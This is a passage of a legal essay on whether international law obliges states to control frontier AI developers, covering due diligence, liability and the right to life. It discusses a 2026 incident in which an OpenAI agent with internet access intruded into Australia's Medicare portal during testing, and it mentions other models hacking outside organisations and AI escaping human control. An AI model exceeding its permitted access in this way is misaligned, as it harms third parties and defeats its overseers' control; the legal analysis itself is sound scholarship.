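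In the climate opinion, the Court likewise combined probability with severity and said that the required standard rises with both. The duty can also apply before any harm has occurred, so a government cannot defend itself by saying that no AI system has yet caused a disaster. It could argue that the probability of a disaster is too low to count as a risk, and the definition does not specify a threshold.

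### How much effort is enough?

The requirements of due diligence depend on the circumstances, and the Court refused to set a formula for them. One factor is how severe the harm could be. A government may reasonably let a company test a spelling checker as it likes, but not a system that might help someone make a biological weapon.

What a government knew, or could have found out, also matters. The Court held that states must actively look for the scientific information they need to assess a risk, so ignorance isn't always an excuse. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine more closely what a state "ought to have known". He thinks a state's technological capability raises the standard, and mentions cyberspace in particular. Governments that run AI testing institutes would find it harder than others to claim they didn't know about a risk.

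A rich state with a capable administration must also do more than a poor one. The Court added that limited means do not excuse a state from doing what it can. For frontier AI, this puts most of the burden on a few countries, above all the United States and China.

Control over AI development can be divided between states. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in another country, that country controls the building and its electricity supply, while the United States can regulate the company. Both states might have duties, but each one's would depend on which part of the activity it could influence.

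Courts may also consider technical standards and other non-binding norms, known as soft law, when judging whether a state took enough care. If a government endorses a voluntary commitment to test dangerous AI models and then allows a company to skip the tests, another state could cite the commitment as evidence of what counts as reasonable care.

States also have procedural duties. A state must ensure that someone assesses the risk of a potentially dangerous activity before it begins. If the activity risks significant harm abroad, the state may have to notify the countries concerned and consult them in good faith, though they can't veto the activity. Under the 2001 articles, the state should wait a reasonable time for a reply, up to six months, before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Six months is a long time in AI development, which is one reason to doubt that governments would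 accept this procedure for every large training run.

### Does the duty reach software?

The best argument for applying these rules to AI is that the idea behind them is older than environmental law. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality in war and the protection of foreigners. In the most famous dispute, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and Britain let the ships leave. In 1872 arbitrators found that Britain had failed to exercise due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million. The two governments had agreed on the rules by treaty beforehand, so the award doesn't prove that customary law required the same. But it shows that lawyers have long been able to apply the standard to cases where a private company builds something dangerous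 for use abroad.

An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, makes the more general point that most international rules are broad or flexible enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice applied the law of war to nuclear weapons, even though much of that law predates them. If a state may not knowingly let people on its territory injure another state with mines, it probably may not let them do so with software either.

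Opponents can point to the 2001 prevention articles, which cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission included those words to exclude policies like monetary policy, because a central bank that raises interest rates may cause a recession abroad, and hardly anyone wants that to be unlawful. Pemmaraju also records that in 1996 the Commission could not easily include damage to the global commons in its project unless the damage physically affected some state's people, property or resources. The articles therefore probably don't cover stolen data or a disrupted online service.

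The Commission's commentary requires the harm to come from the physical nature of the activity itself, so the articles would not apply to an AI system merely because it caused a power cut or an epidemic. The commentary gives the example of a weapons store, where the risk of an explosion counts but the risk that someone will later use the weapons in a war does not. A model that escaped its developer's control during training might resemble the explosion, while a terrorist's misuse of a released model would resemble the later war. Even the first comparison is imperfect, since the danger of an escaped model comes from what the software does rather than from the physical properties of the computers. Anyone who relies on the articles has to deal with this problem, although the articles are not a treaty and customary law might reach further than they do.

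States have discussed the Corfu Channel duty at length in connection with hacking, and they disagree about it. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that no state should knowingly let anyone on its territory use information technology to commit an international wrong. According to UNIDIR, a 2021 report from the same process explained that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or another state has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to stop the act. The norm does not require a government to monitor everything on its networks.

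Some governments nonetheless think the duty is binding. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have published positions saying so, as did the African Union in 2024. Britain, Israel and New Zealand are not persuaded that states have accepted a binding rule about cyberspace. Britain argues that states would not have called the rule a voluntary norm if they believed the law already required it. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has not accepted such a rule either. Australia says a state "should" take reasonable steps if it knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory and can stop it, which falls short of claiming a firm legal right.

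The disagreement depends largely on whether cyberspace needs its own customary rule. If it does, the sceptics have the better argument, because state practice is thin and governments have repeatedly used the word "voluntary". If *Corfu Channel* already covers everything on a state's territory, including servers, the sceptics need to show that states have made an exception for cyberspace, and they have not shown this. The second view is more convincing. The judgment contains no list of technologies, and a government that doubts there is a cyber-specific rule is not claiming that it may knowingly shelter hackers. Extending the duty from hackers to AI agents is a smaller step than extending it from mines to hackers.

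The case for applying the no-harm principle to AI is weaker, because the Court's modern statements of the principle are about the environment. A judge could refuse to extend it to AI without contradicting any of them. For purely digital harm, the duty to assess and prevent risks in advance is probably not yet settled law. The case for such a duty is considerably stronger for AI that could kill people in other countries, because it would be odd to require precautions against fumes but not against something more lethal. Still, no international court has decided whether the duty covers AI.

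### The International Law Commission takes up the question

The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work. In her introductory first report, presented in 2026, she surveyed the history of due diligence and considered which elements are common to different areas of law, potentially including information technology. She did not settle whether there is a general duty of due diligence or only a standard that applies to particular duties. The Commission's *Due diligence in international law* still lists the topic as work in progress.

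In a lecture announced by the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the climate opinion had made it possible to recognise a general customary obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states. Several states argued for similar duties during the climate proceedings, including one that would extend beyond the environment and cover harm that is not significant. If the Commission eventually recognises such an obligation, lawyers will be able to apply it to AI with much more confidence.

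Oyarzábal warns against treating environmental law as a template for other fields. Its rules are the most developed, but some may not suit other subjects. He notes that the International Law Association, another body of international lawyers, stopped its study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method that covered every field. The Commission's own project is likely to take years.

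### The Medicare intrusion, before and after OpenAI noticed

A claim under the Corfu Channel duty would almost certainly fail for the period between the intrusion on 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it on 11 August. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and nothing suggests that the American government did. Australia could argue that the government should have known, but states have been careful not to accept a duty to monitor all activity on their networks, and monitoring a company's internal tests would be even more intrusive.

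Under the no-harm principle, Australia could complain about the lack of precautions before the test. The agent did little damage, but this would not entirely defeat the argument, because one should judge a precaution by the risk at the time. An agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards might have done something much worse. But it is uncertain how much of this risk was foreseeable in June. The International Bar Association's *AI accountability* reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, within a few weeks of one another in 2026, that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Those disclosures would make a similar incident in 2027 much harder to excuse.

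The United States could not easily claim that it had no power over AI companies. On 12 June 2026, six days before the intrusion, its Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the administration's measures amount in practice to a licensing system, although the president's executive order disclaims one.

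This is strong evidence that officials can order a company to withdraw a model they know about, but they may have had no way of knowing that OpenAI was running this test. Australia would have to argue that a government able to take models off the market could also have required developers to assess and contain agents during internal testing. That seems reasonable, at least for the largest developers. It is much less clear whether international law required this in June 2026, given the doubts about software and the severity of the risk.

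The legal position changes on 11 August, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion from then on and took 30 days to warn Australia. But the company's knowledge doesn't automatically count as the government's. If OpenAI had told American officials in August and they had kept quiet, their position would have been quite similar to Albania's, since a warning would have taken almost no effort and others could still exploit the portal's flaw. There is no public evidence that this happened.

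If officials did not know, Australia's best argument is that the United States should have required AI companies to report such incidents quickly, so it could pass on warnings. Otherwise a government could avoid the Corfu Channel duty by deliberately staying uninformed. The Court's view that states must actively seek information about risks supports this argument, but the Court was discussing the environment, and a general duty to set up incident reporting for AI would be new.

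By late September the United States certainly knew about the intrusion, because Australia had made it public. From then on, it could not claim to be unaware that American companies' agents were breaking into foreign systems. If the same kind of incident happened again and the government had not tried to prevent it, Australia would have a stronger claim than it did after the original intrusion.

### Training that might be catastrophic

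The Medicare incident was minor, so a weak claim about it does not show that the law has little bearing on frontier training. If a training run carries even a small chance of killing large numbers of people in other countries, the severity of the harm raises the standard of care. The harm would also be physical, which removes part of the objection about software.

The main difficulty is evidence, because experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely that is. In the climate opinion, by contrast, the Court called for stringent due diligence because the science was "indisputably established", and it could rely on decades of reports from a UN scientific panel. But the Court also held that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of a potential risk. This precautionary principle requires much less than scientific agreement. Several heads of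 AI companies have said publicly that their technology might endanger humanity. A government that hosts those companies can reasonably doubt the warnings, but it would have trouble calling them implausible without investigating.

If the no-harm principle applies, a state should at least require developers to assess catastrophic risks before a dangerous run, check the assessments itself and make sure it can stop the run. It should also share what it learns with other countries, and not just a few neighbours, because a catastrophe could affect everyone. The Institute of International Law's resolution requires notice to all other states when an activity endangers areas such as the high seas, and the same reasoning would apply to AI.

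Sceptics can reply that governments don't behave as if they had such a duty. As far as is publicly known, no state has formally notified the rest of the world before a training run, and no other state has claimed that it should have. This is a serious objection to the idea that customary law specifically requires states to give notice about AI, but a weaker one to the general duty to prevent harm, which states accepted long before AI training runs began.

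A government that took no precautions and made no attempt to cooperate would probably also have a weak defence if it argued that developers elsewhere would soon build the same system. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in the *Bosnian Genocide* case, holding that a state cannot excuse its inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded. In the climate opinion, it also found that each state has a duty even when many contribute to the harm. These rulings would not oblige the United States to stop training while China continued.

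Due diligence does not ban frontier training. A government that honestly assessed the danger, imposed sensible safeguards and then allowed a training run might comply with the law even if a disaster followed. Some people think no safeguards available today could make such a run acceptable, and a court that agreed might conclude that reasonable care meant refusing permission. Given the same evidence, another court could accept regular testing as enough. Neither court could derive a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP from the word "reasonable", so states that want a common limit would have to agree on one.

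## What can an injured state claim, and from whom?

If Australia gets past all these difficulties and shows that the United States broke a duty to control its AI developers, its claim under international law is against the United States, not OpenAI. To get money from the company, Australia has to sue under domestic law, probably in an Australian or American court.

Private lawsuits across borders are also difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a comparative study of who should pay for AI harm abroad, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He never sued, but if he had, a court would have had to decide whether it had jurisdiction and which country's law applied.

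### What the wrongdoing state owes

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state must stop a continuing wrongful act (cessation). The Medicare intrusion ended long ago, but a failure to regulate can continue for years, so Australia could demand that the United States start supervising developers' internal tests. It could also ask for guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances justify them, such as a rule requiring companies to report intrusions within days. Australia would not have to prove damage to make either demand. For a minor incident like this one, both are probably worth more than financial compensation.

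If the breach caused damage, the responsible state also owes reparation, which can take three forms. Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, for example by deleting copied files. A state does not owe restitution when it is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as when a dangerous model would have to be recalled after thousands of people have downloaded it. Compensation covers financial losses that restitution does not repair, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion and fixing the portal. Satisfaction addresses injury that can't be measured in money, usually through an acknowledgement or a formal apology. OpenAI's apology to Australia does not count as satisfaction from the United States, because it came from a company.

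The victim's negligence can reduce the award. American lawyers would surely point out that Medicare's portal let a visitor run commands without a password.

International courts have seldom awarded compensation between states. The International Court of Justice did so once in the twentieth century, in *Corfu Channel*, and has dealt with compensation in three cases since, according to Paparinskis's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, the proposal that led the Commission to take up the subject. The awards have been small compared with the claims. Costa Rica asked Nicaragua for about $6.7 million over damage to a wetland and received about $379,000. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sought more than $11 billion from Uganda over a war, and in 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

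### Proving that the breach caused the damage

Reparation requires a link between the breach and particular damage. Marques, a researcher in cybersecurity law, divides this into factual and legal causation. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. Legal causation means that the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

Factual causation is especially hard to prove when the breach is a failure to regulate, because the judges have to guess what proper regulation would have achieved. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Serbia committed a breach by not trying to prevent the massacre, but Bosnia received no compensation because it had not shown with enough certainty that trying would have worked. The United States could likewise argue that even a well-regulated OpenAI might have made the same mistake.

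The Court was more generous to Congo. For Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied, it made Uganda prove that its failures had *not* caused a particular injury. Victims of an AI accident would want the same reversal, since developers hold most of the evidence. The precedent only partly helps them, because Uganda's army controlled Ituri far more closely than the American government controls OpenAI.

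Opaque models are a limited obstacle to proving causation, at least in an incident like this one. An injured state can show that the agent needed internet access to break into the portal without explaining why the agent did it. For legal causation, Marques relies on foreseeability. He cites Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly designed for particular industrial systems but spread beyond them. He argues that a state that releases such a tool should answer for risks of that kind, and for well-known tricks such as poisoning a model's training data. He is writing about states' own cyber operations, so a government that merely failed to regulate a company could more easily object.

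Claims are even harder to make when several parties contributed to the harm. If terrorists made a pathogen with advice from three chatbots, one of them a modified version of a model that anyone can download, each developer's home government could say that the other two chatbots would have been enough. If the terrorists could have found the same advice in a library, every government could say that they didn't need any of the chatbots.

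In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice addressed a similar argument among governments about greenhouse gases. It kept its usual test for causation, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", and called the test flexible enough for the climate. It rejected both some governments' claim that climate change is too diffuse for causation to be established and others' claim that causation should be presumed. A claimant must show that climate change caused the event and then how much of the damage is due to a particular state's wrongful conduct. It may pursue one responsible state without pursuing the others, and a court can allocate part of the injury to each. If damage clearly occurred but its extent is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a lump sum on grounds of fairness.

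These principles would help a state bringing a claim over AI harm, but part of the Court's reasoning does not transfer. The judges noted that scientists can work out each state's total emissions. AI has no equivalent figure, because adding up the computing power each country has used for training would not show whose model caused a given accident. The Court also didn't apply its test to any actual state. Courtoy's *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* reports that several judges complained that the answers on legal consequences were too general.

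The test for causation is also unsettled outside the Court. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, notes that investment tribunals variously look for a sufficient link, foreseeability or a proximate cause. He wants the Commission to explain how these ideas fit together and what proof each requires, rather than choose one label. He also supports a safeguard against compensation so large that it cripples the state that pays. That safeguard could matter a great deal after an AI disaster, but it would leave victims with less compensation.

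### Claims by states that suffered no harm

States owe some duties, called *erga omnes* ("towards all") obligations, to the whole international community. In the climate opinion, the Court included the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate among these, because all states share an interest in commons such as the atmosphere. Any state can therefore complain of a breach. A state that suffered no injury can demand an end to the breach, guarantees of non-repetition and reparation for the victims, but no reparation for itself. However, Oyarzábal considers it still open whether an uninjured state can seek compensation on a victim's behalf.

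Treaties can create a narrower kind of obligation, owed to all the parties rather than to all states. The Gambia relied on such obligations under the Genocide Convention in its case against Myanmar, as Canada and the Netherlands did under the Convention against Torture in their case against Syria. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026), a review of the climate opinion a year later, observes that such cases have become common. They still require consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

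It is unclear whether a duty to control dangerous AI would be owed to all states. The hacking of a government health portal looks like an ordinary dispute between two countries, because a government server is not a global commons. The case for a duty owed to all states is much stronger for a training run that might kill people everywhere, because every state has an interest in stopping it.

Under Article 42 of the articles on state responsibility, every other party to a treaty counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all. The standard example is disarmament, where one country's secret weapons undermine everyone else's reason to disarm. A cap on AI training would arguably work the same way, and each of the other parties could then respond to a violation in its own right.

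### Countermeasures

A state with no court to go to may still be able to take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer. Australia, for instance, might stop performing part of a data-sharing agreement with the United States. If no treaty obliged Australia to buy OpenAI's products, it could stop buying them without relying on this doctrine, since an unfriendly act can be lawful.

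Countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it. Before acting, the injured state has to demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They cannot involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach the protections of diplomats and embassies. The state must suspend them if the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, and end them once the wrongdoer has complied.

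Proportionality would permit only very limited countermeasures in response to the Medicare intrusion. A state that takes countermeasures when it is mistaken about the original breach also commits a wrong of its own. Countermeasures favour stronger states, too. Australia relies on the United States for its defence, so it has obvious reasons not to start a dispute in which each country suspends its obligations to the other.

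Whether uninjured states may take countermeasures is unresolved. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but does not define the term. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many governments that Russia had not attacked froze its central bank's reserves, and some lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. Others think that allowing such countermeasures would let powerful countries appoint themselves enforcers. The same dispute would arise if a coalition of uninjured states punished a state for hosting a reckless AI developer.

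### Harm when nobody broke the law

A government that took every reasonable precaution is not responsible for an accident that happens anyway. Pemmaraju recalls an early proposal in the Commission to make states liable for such harm without proof of fault. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. The Commission eventually proposed making the operator liable instead, meaning the person in command or control of the activity.

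The non-binding *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) recommend that each state make operators liable even without fault and require them to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. In some cases, the state should also set up an industry fund. If these sources are not enough, it should find additional money. Foreign victims should have the same access to its courts as its own citizens.

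This would be a sensible starting point for AI, but two definitions cause problems. "Damage" covers injury and harm to property or the environment, so it probably doesn't include copied statistics or purely financial losses. "Operator" is easy to apply to OpenAI's own test but hard to apply to a model that anybody can download. The person running it at the time of the accident may be a student with no money, while the company that trained it is arguably no longer in control.

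Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, without a cap and even if the state was not at fault. This includes private launches from its territory. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed C$6.04 million of it. Although Canada did not have to prove fault, it recovered only about half its claim and a fifth of its costs, because the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

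For nuclear accidents, by contrast, the main treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, direct nearly all claims to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. The operator is strictly liable but can usually limit its liability to a fixed amount, for which it must have insurance. The cap makes the risk insurable but leaves victims or taxpayers with any loss above it. A 1997 protocol raised the minimum cap under the Vienna Convention to about $400 million. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident, which Japan handled under its own law with no cap on the operator's liability, has passed ten trillion yen, well over a hundred times that amount. The Soviet Union, which had joined neither convention, paid other countries nothing after Chernobyl.

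### A worldwide fund for AI victims

In a January 2026 paper, Tran considers whether a global system of compensation for AI harm could draw on nuclear liability, vaccine-injury schemes and financial regulation. The elements Tran takes from them include strict liability, pooled funds and rules that direct claims to one responsible party. Tran explicitly does not propose a particular institution, so the paper leaves open who would pay, how much, and what would trigger a payment.

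Tran is more useful in explaining why such a fund would be hard to build. Insurers can price risks when victims are easy to identify and losses easy to count, and some have begun to cover chatbots' mistakes. They have no comparable way to price an AI attack on a power grid or an escalating military crisis. Tran also questions why the public should underwrite AI companies, since commercial AI does not clearly provide a public good as vaccines do. A levy on developers would answer that objection, at least until a disaster cost more than the fund held. The bigger obstacle is political, because the countries that would have to contribute most are competing with each other over AI.

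### Harm that leaves nobody to compensate

Tran accepts that a catastrophe could be too large for any single state to remedy. Human extinction would rule out both restitution and compensation, because no claimant, court or defendant would be left.

The threat of liability gives developers too little reason to avoid the largest disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected liability is at most $10 billion, a hundredth of that. For human extinction, its expected liability is zero, because nobody would be left to claim compensation. The American law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. That might work in American courts, but the law of state responsibility does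 not provide for punitive damages.

A claim about extinction is useful only before the event, as a demand that a state stop or control a dangerous project. The articles on state responsibility make this difficult, because a state that must prevent a given event breaches that obligation only when the event occurs. The climate opinion is more helpful, because the Court treated a failure of due diligence as wrongful whether or not it causes harm. A state could rely on that to challenge a training run in advance, if it knew about the run in time and had a court that could hear the claim.

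### What a liability clause would have to settle

An AI treaty would need to specify who pays for accidents that people survive. It could make the developer liable for internal tests and for models it runs itself, but it would need a separate rule for models that others download and modify. It should state whether victims must prove fault and whether damage includes lost data and interrupted services. If the treaty caps liability, it also has to provide for losses above the cap, through an industry fund, the developer's home state or both.

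The treaty should have a separate rule on causation. It could require developers to keep records of what their agents do, and presume causation against any developer that fails to produce them. The treaty should also name the courts that will hear claims and specify whether victims in non-party countries can use them.

Drafters must also decide whether the clause replaces the general law of state responsibility. The governments that adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change recorded that its "loss and damage" mechanism provided no basis for liability or compensation. The Court still applied the ordinary rules because it found no clear intention to exclude them. If an AI treaty is equally unclear, a state could pay everything the liability clause required and still face a claim for the rest of the loss.

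## Does the right to life oblige states to act on catastrophic AI risk?

States owe most of the duties discussed so far to each other, but under human-rights law they also owe duties to people, including their own citizens. If the right to life obliges governments to protect people from dangerous AI, Americans have a claim against their own government when it does nothing, and they don't need to show that harm crossed a border.

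In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states must regulate AI development now, without waiting for proof that it is dangerous. They reason that AI might cause human extinction, although nobody knows how likely this is. In their view, international law contains a general principle of precaution that covers uncertain threats of every kind, not only environmental ones. They add that the right to life requires states not only to refrain from killing people but also to protect them, a duty lawyers call a positive obligation.

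The argument depends on states' positive obligation to protect life because private companies build most frontier AI, and human-rights treaties bind states, not companies. Under the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid harming people's rights, but the principles are not legally binding.

### Is the threat credible enough to matter legally?

Druzin and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out extinction, not that it is likely. They cite warnings from prominent scientists and a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They overstate the survey's findings when they add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or more, because it asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible.

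A probability of catastrophe above zero can't be enough to create a legal duty, because almost any activity would meet that test. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a right-to-life complaint from a woman who feared that the particle collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create black holes and destroy the Earth. The court held that she had to explain coherently how the harm would happen, however large it might be. Otherwise, anyone could stop a research project by inventing a theory that it would cause a catastrophe.

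The AI case is much stronger than the CERN case. CERN's physicists had studied the danger and found none, whereas many leading AI researchers and some of the people building the technology think the danger is real. On 23 September 2026, AI developers, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the UN Security Council that AI systems could escape human control and help people make biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*).

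Companies can have selfish reasons for giving such warnings. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026) points to the approaching American midterm elections, the companies' planned stock-market listings and their interest in setting the terms of their own regulation. These motives are a good reason for governments to investigate the warnings independently.

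Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They candidly put extinction from AI in the third group, which makes their case harder to argue. The evidence seems strong enough to support a duty to investigate and adopt basic safeguards, but a duty to prohibit frontier training would need stronger evidence.

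### Does precaution apply outside the environment?

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. Its best-known formulation is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use gaps in the science as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against "environmental degradation".

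Those last two words are a problem for applying the principle to AI. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle was always meant to protect people, since the same declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. They also show that it has spread to public health. Treaties on toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms include it, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety lets governments adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient. EU courts treat precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers health and consumer safety.

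This is good evidence that precaution is useful outside environmental policy, but weaker evidence that it binds states everywhere. Governments wrote it into treaties on particular subjects, which they would have had less need to do if it were already a general rule.

WTO adjudicators have twice declined to decide whether the precautionary principle is part of general or customary international law. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States argued that precaution was an "approach" and not a rule of customary law. The WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a dispute about genetically modified crops, a WTO panel noted that the legal debate continued and that no international court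 had recognised the principle as general or customary law.

Courts have become more receptive to precaution since then. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards making it customary law, and the International Court of Justice relied on it in its 2025 climate opinion. But both concerned the environment. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks precaution obliges states to act, wrote in 2007 that in general international law its reach "is restricted to the environment". No international court has applied a general precautionary rule to a technology like AI.

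So the second premise is the weakest in the argument. Druzin and colleagues show that precaution could sensibly be extended to AI, but they don't show that states have accepted the extension. The United States would be especially hard to bind, since it has long disputed that precaution is customary law even for food.

### Must states act, or may they?

Even where precaution applies, lawyers disagree about what it does. The Rio wording rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but leaves a government free to give other reasons, such as cost.

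The law of the sea tribunal went further in its 2011 opinion on countries that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It held that these countries must take precautions wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks", and that ignoring those indications would breach their duty of due diligence. In its view, precaution helps determine how much care a state must take when it already has a duty to do so. This does not mean that precaution creates a duty where none exists.

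Others read the principle as a permission that a government can use to defend itself against complaints that it restricted a dangerous product without proof. In a 2001 dispute about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A government could use that reasoning to defend restrictions on frontier AI, but the reasoning would not oblige it to impose any.

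The most demanding version would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an AI company to show that its model was safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers hold most of the information about their own systems, but they concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice held in the *Pulp Mills* case that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

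Critics of the precautionary principle object that it ignores the benefits of new technology. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that under the Rio Declaration, precautionary measures need only be cost-effective, meaning that they achieve a given level of safety at the lowest cost, and governments need not weigh safety against every lost benefit. They also point out that Cass Sunstein, the principle's most influential critic, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

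That is a reply to those who would ignore the risk altogether, but it doesn't establish how much a government must do to reduce it. The right to life can also be a reason to develop AI faster. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which Druzin and colleagues cite, encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life. If a powerful model might help cure diseases, a government that delays it for ten years could be responsible for deaths too.

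### The right to life as a duty to protect

The case for a duty is stronger if it starts from the right to life and uses precaution only to interpret that right. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main worldwide treaty protecting that right, recognizes every human being's inherent right to life, requires the law to protect it, and forbids arbitrary killing. The requirement of legal protection is the textual basis for states' positive obligation to protect life.

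In General Comment 36 (2019), the Human Rights Committee, the independent expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 6 as requiring states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. This matters for extinction because a legal claim would be useful only before it happened.

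The Committee's list of threats includes industrial accidents, disease and environmental damage. It does not include loss of control over AI, but the list is open-ended, and Druzin and colleagues reasonably conclude that the source of the danger doesn't matter. The Committee also endorsed a precautionary approach, though only when it discussed the environment.

General comments are not binding. The International Court of Justice has said that it gives "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations, but governments sometimes reject them. The United States objected to parts of General Comment 36 while the Committee was drafting it.

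The Committee has also been more cautious in actual cases than its general statements suggest. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had failed to protect their low-lying islands from the rising sea. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent, since the Committee considered dangers ten to fifteen years away. But the islanders lost on the right to life. The Committee thought Australia still had time to protect or relocate them, and found violations only of their rights to home and family life and to their culture. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to act on AI. The reply is that a sea wall can be built as the water rises, but safeguards added after humans lose control of an AI system may come too late.

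### The European test, strict and loose

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, has developed a more detailed test. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The family complained that the police had ignored warning signs. The Court held that authorities violate the right to life if they know or ought to know of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person and do not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The family lost because the police did not have enough reason to expect the attack.

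If courts applied the *Osman* test to catastrophic AI risk, claims would nearly always fail because no identified person is in danger, the risk is disputed, and a disaster may be years away.

But when an activity is dangerous, the Court does not require the victims to be identifiable in advance. In 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Court held that a state must have laws and institutions that deter threats to life from any activity, public or private, and especially from industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Turkey owed this duty to everyone living beside the tip.

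Druzin and colleagues rely on this line of cases to argue that states must regulate uncertain threats. The cases support their argument, but the facts were less uncertain than Druzin and colleagues suggest. Everyone knew that methane explodes, and the Court found that the Turkish authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living there. The uncertainty was about when the explosion would happen. With AI, experts disagree about whether a deadly mechanism exists at all.

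A more recent judgment, *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), closes part of that gap. Criminal groups had dumped and burned toxic waste around Naples for decades, and the Court held that Italy had violated the right to life by responding too slowly. Taking a precautionary approach, it held that Italy had to protect residents even though science could not establish exactly how the pollution had affected each person's health. Still, nobody doubted that the waste was there or that such waste is harmful.

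The European cases therefore support a duty to regulate frontier AI as a dangerous activity, if the claimant can persuade a court that it is one. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems make this easier, because they show that developers sometimes lose track of what their systems do. The incidents don't show, however, that such systems could kill people on a large scale.

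### What the climate rulings decided

Human-rights courts have had their best opportunity to consider a worldwide danger in climate change cases. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, which exposed them to deadly heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by sixteen votes to one. It held that a state must adopt and apply rules capable of mitigating climate change, and found that Switzerland had missed its past targets and had not quantified how much carbon it could still emit.

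The Court based this on the right to private and family life and found it unnecessary to decide whether the right to life applied, so the ruling does not settle whether that right obliges states to act on catastrophic AI risk. The Court indicated that the right to life would require a "real and imminent" risk, meaning a serious and ascertainable threat that is close enough in place and time.

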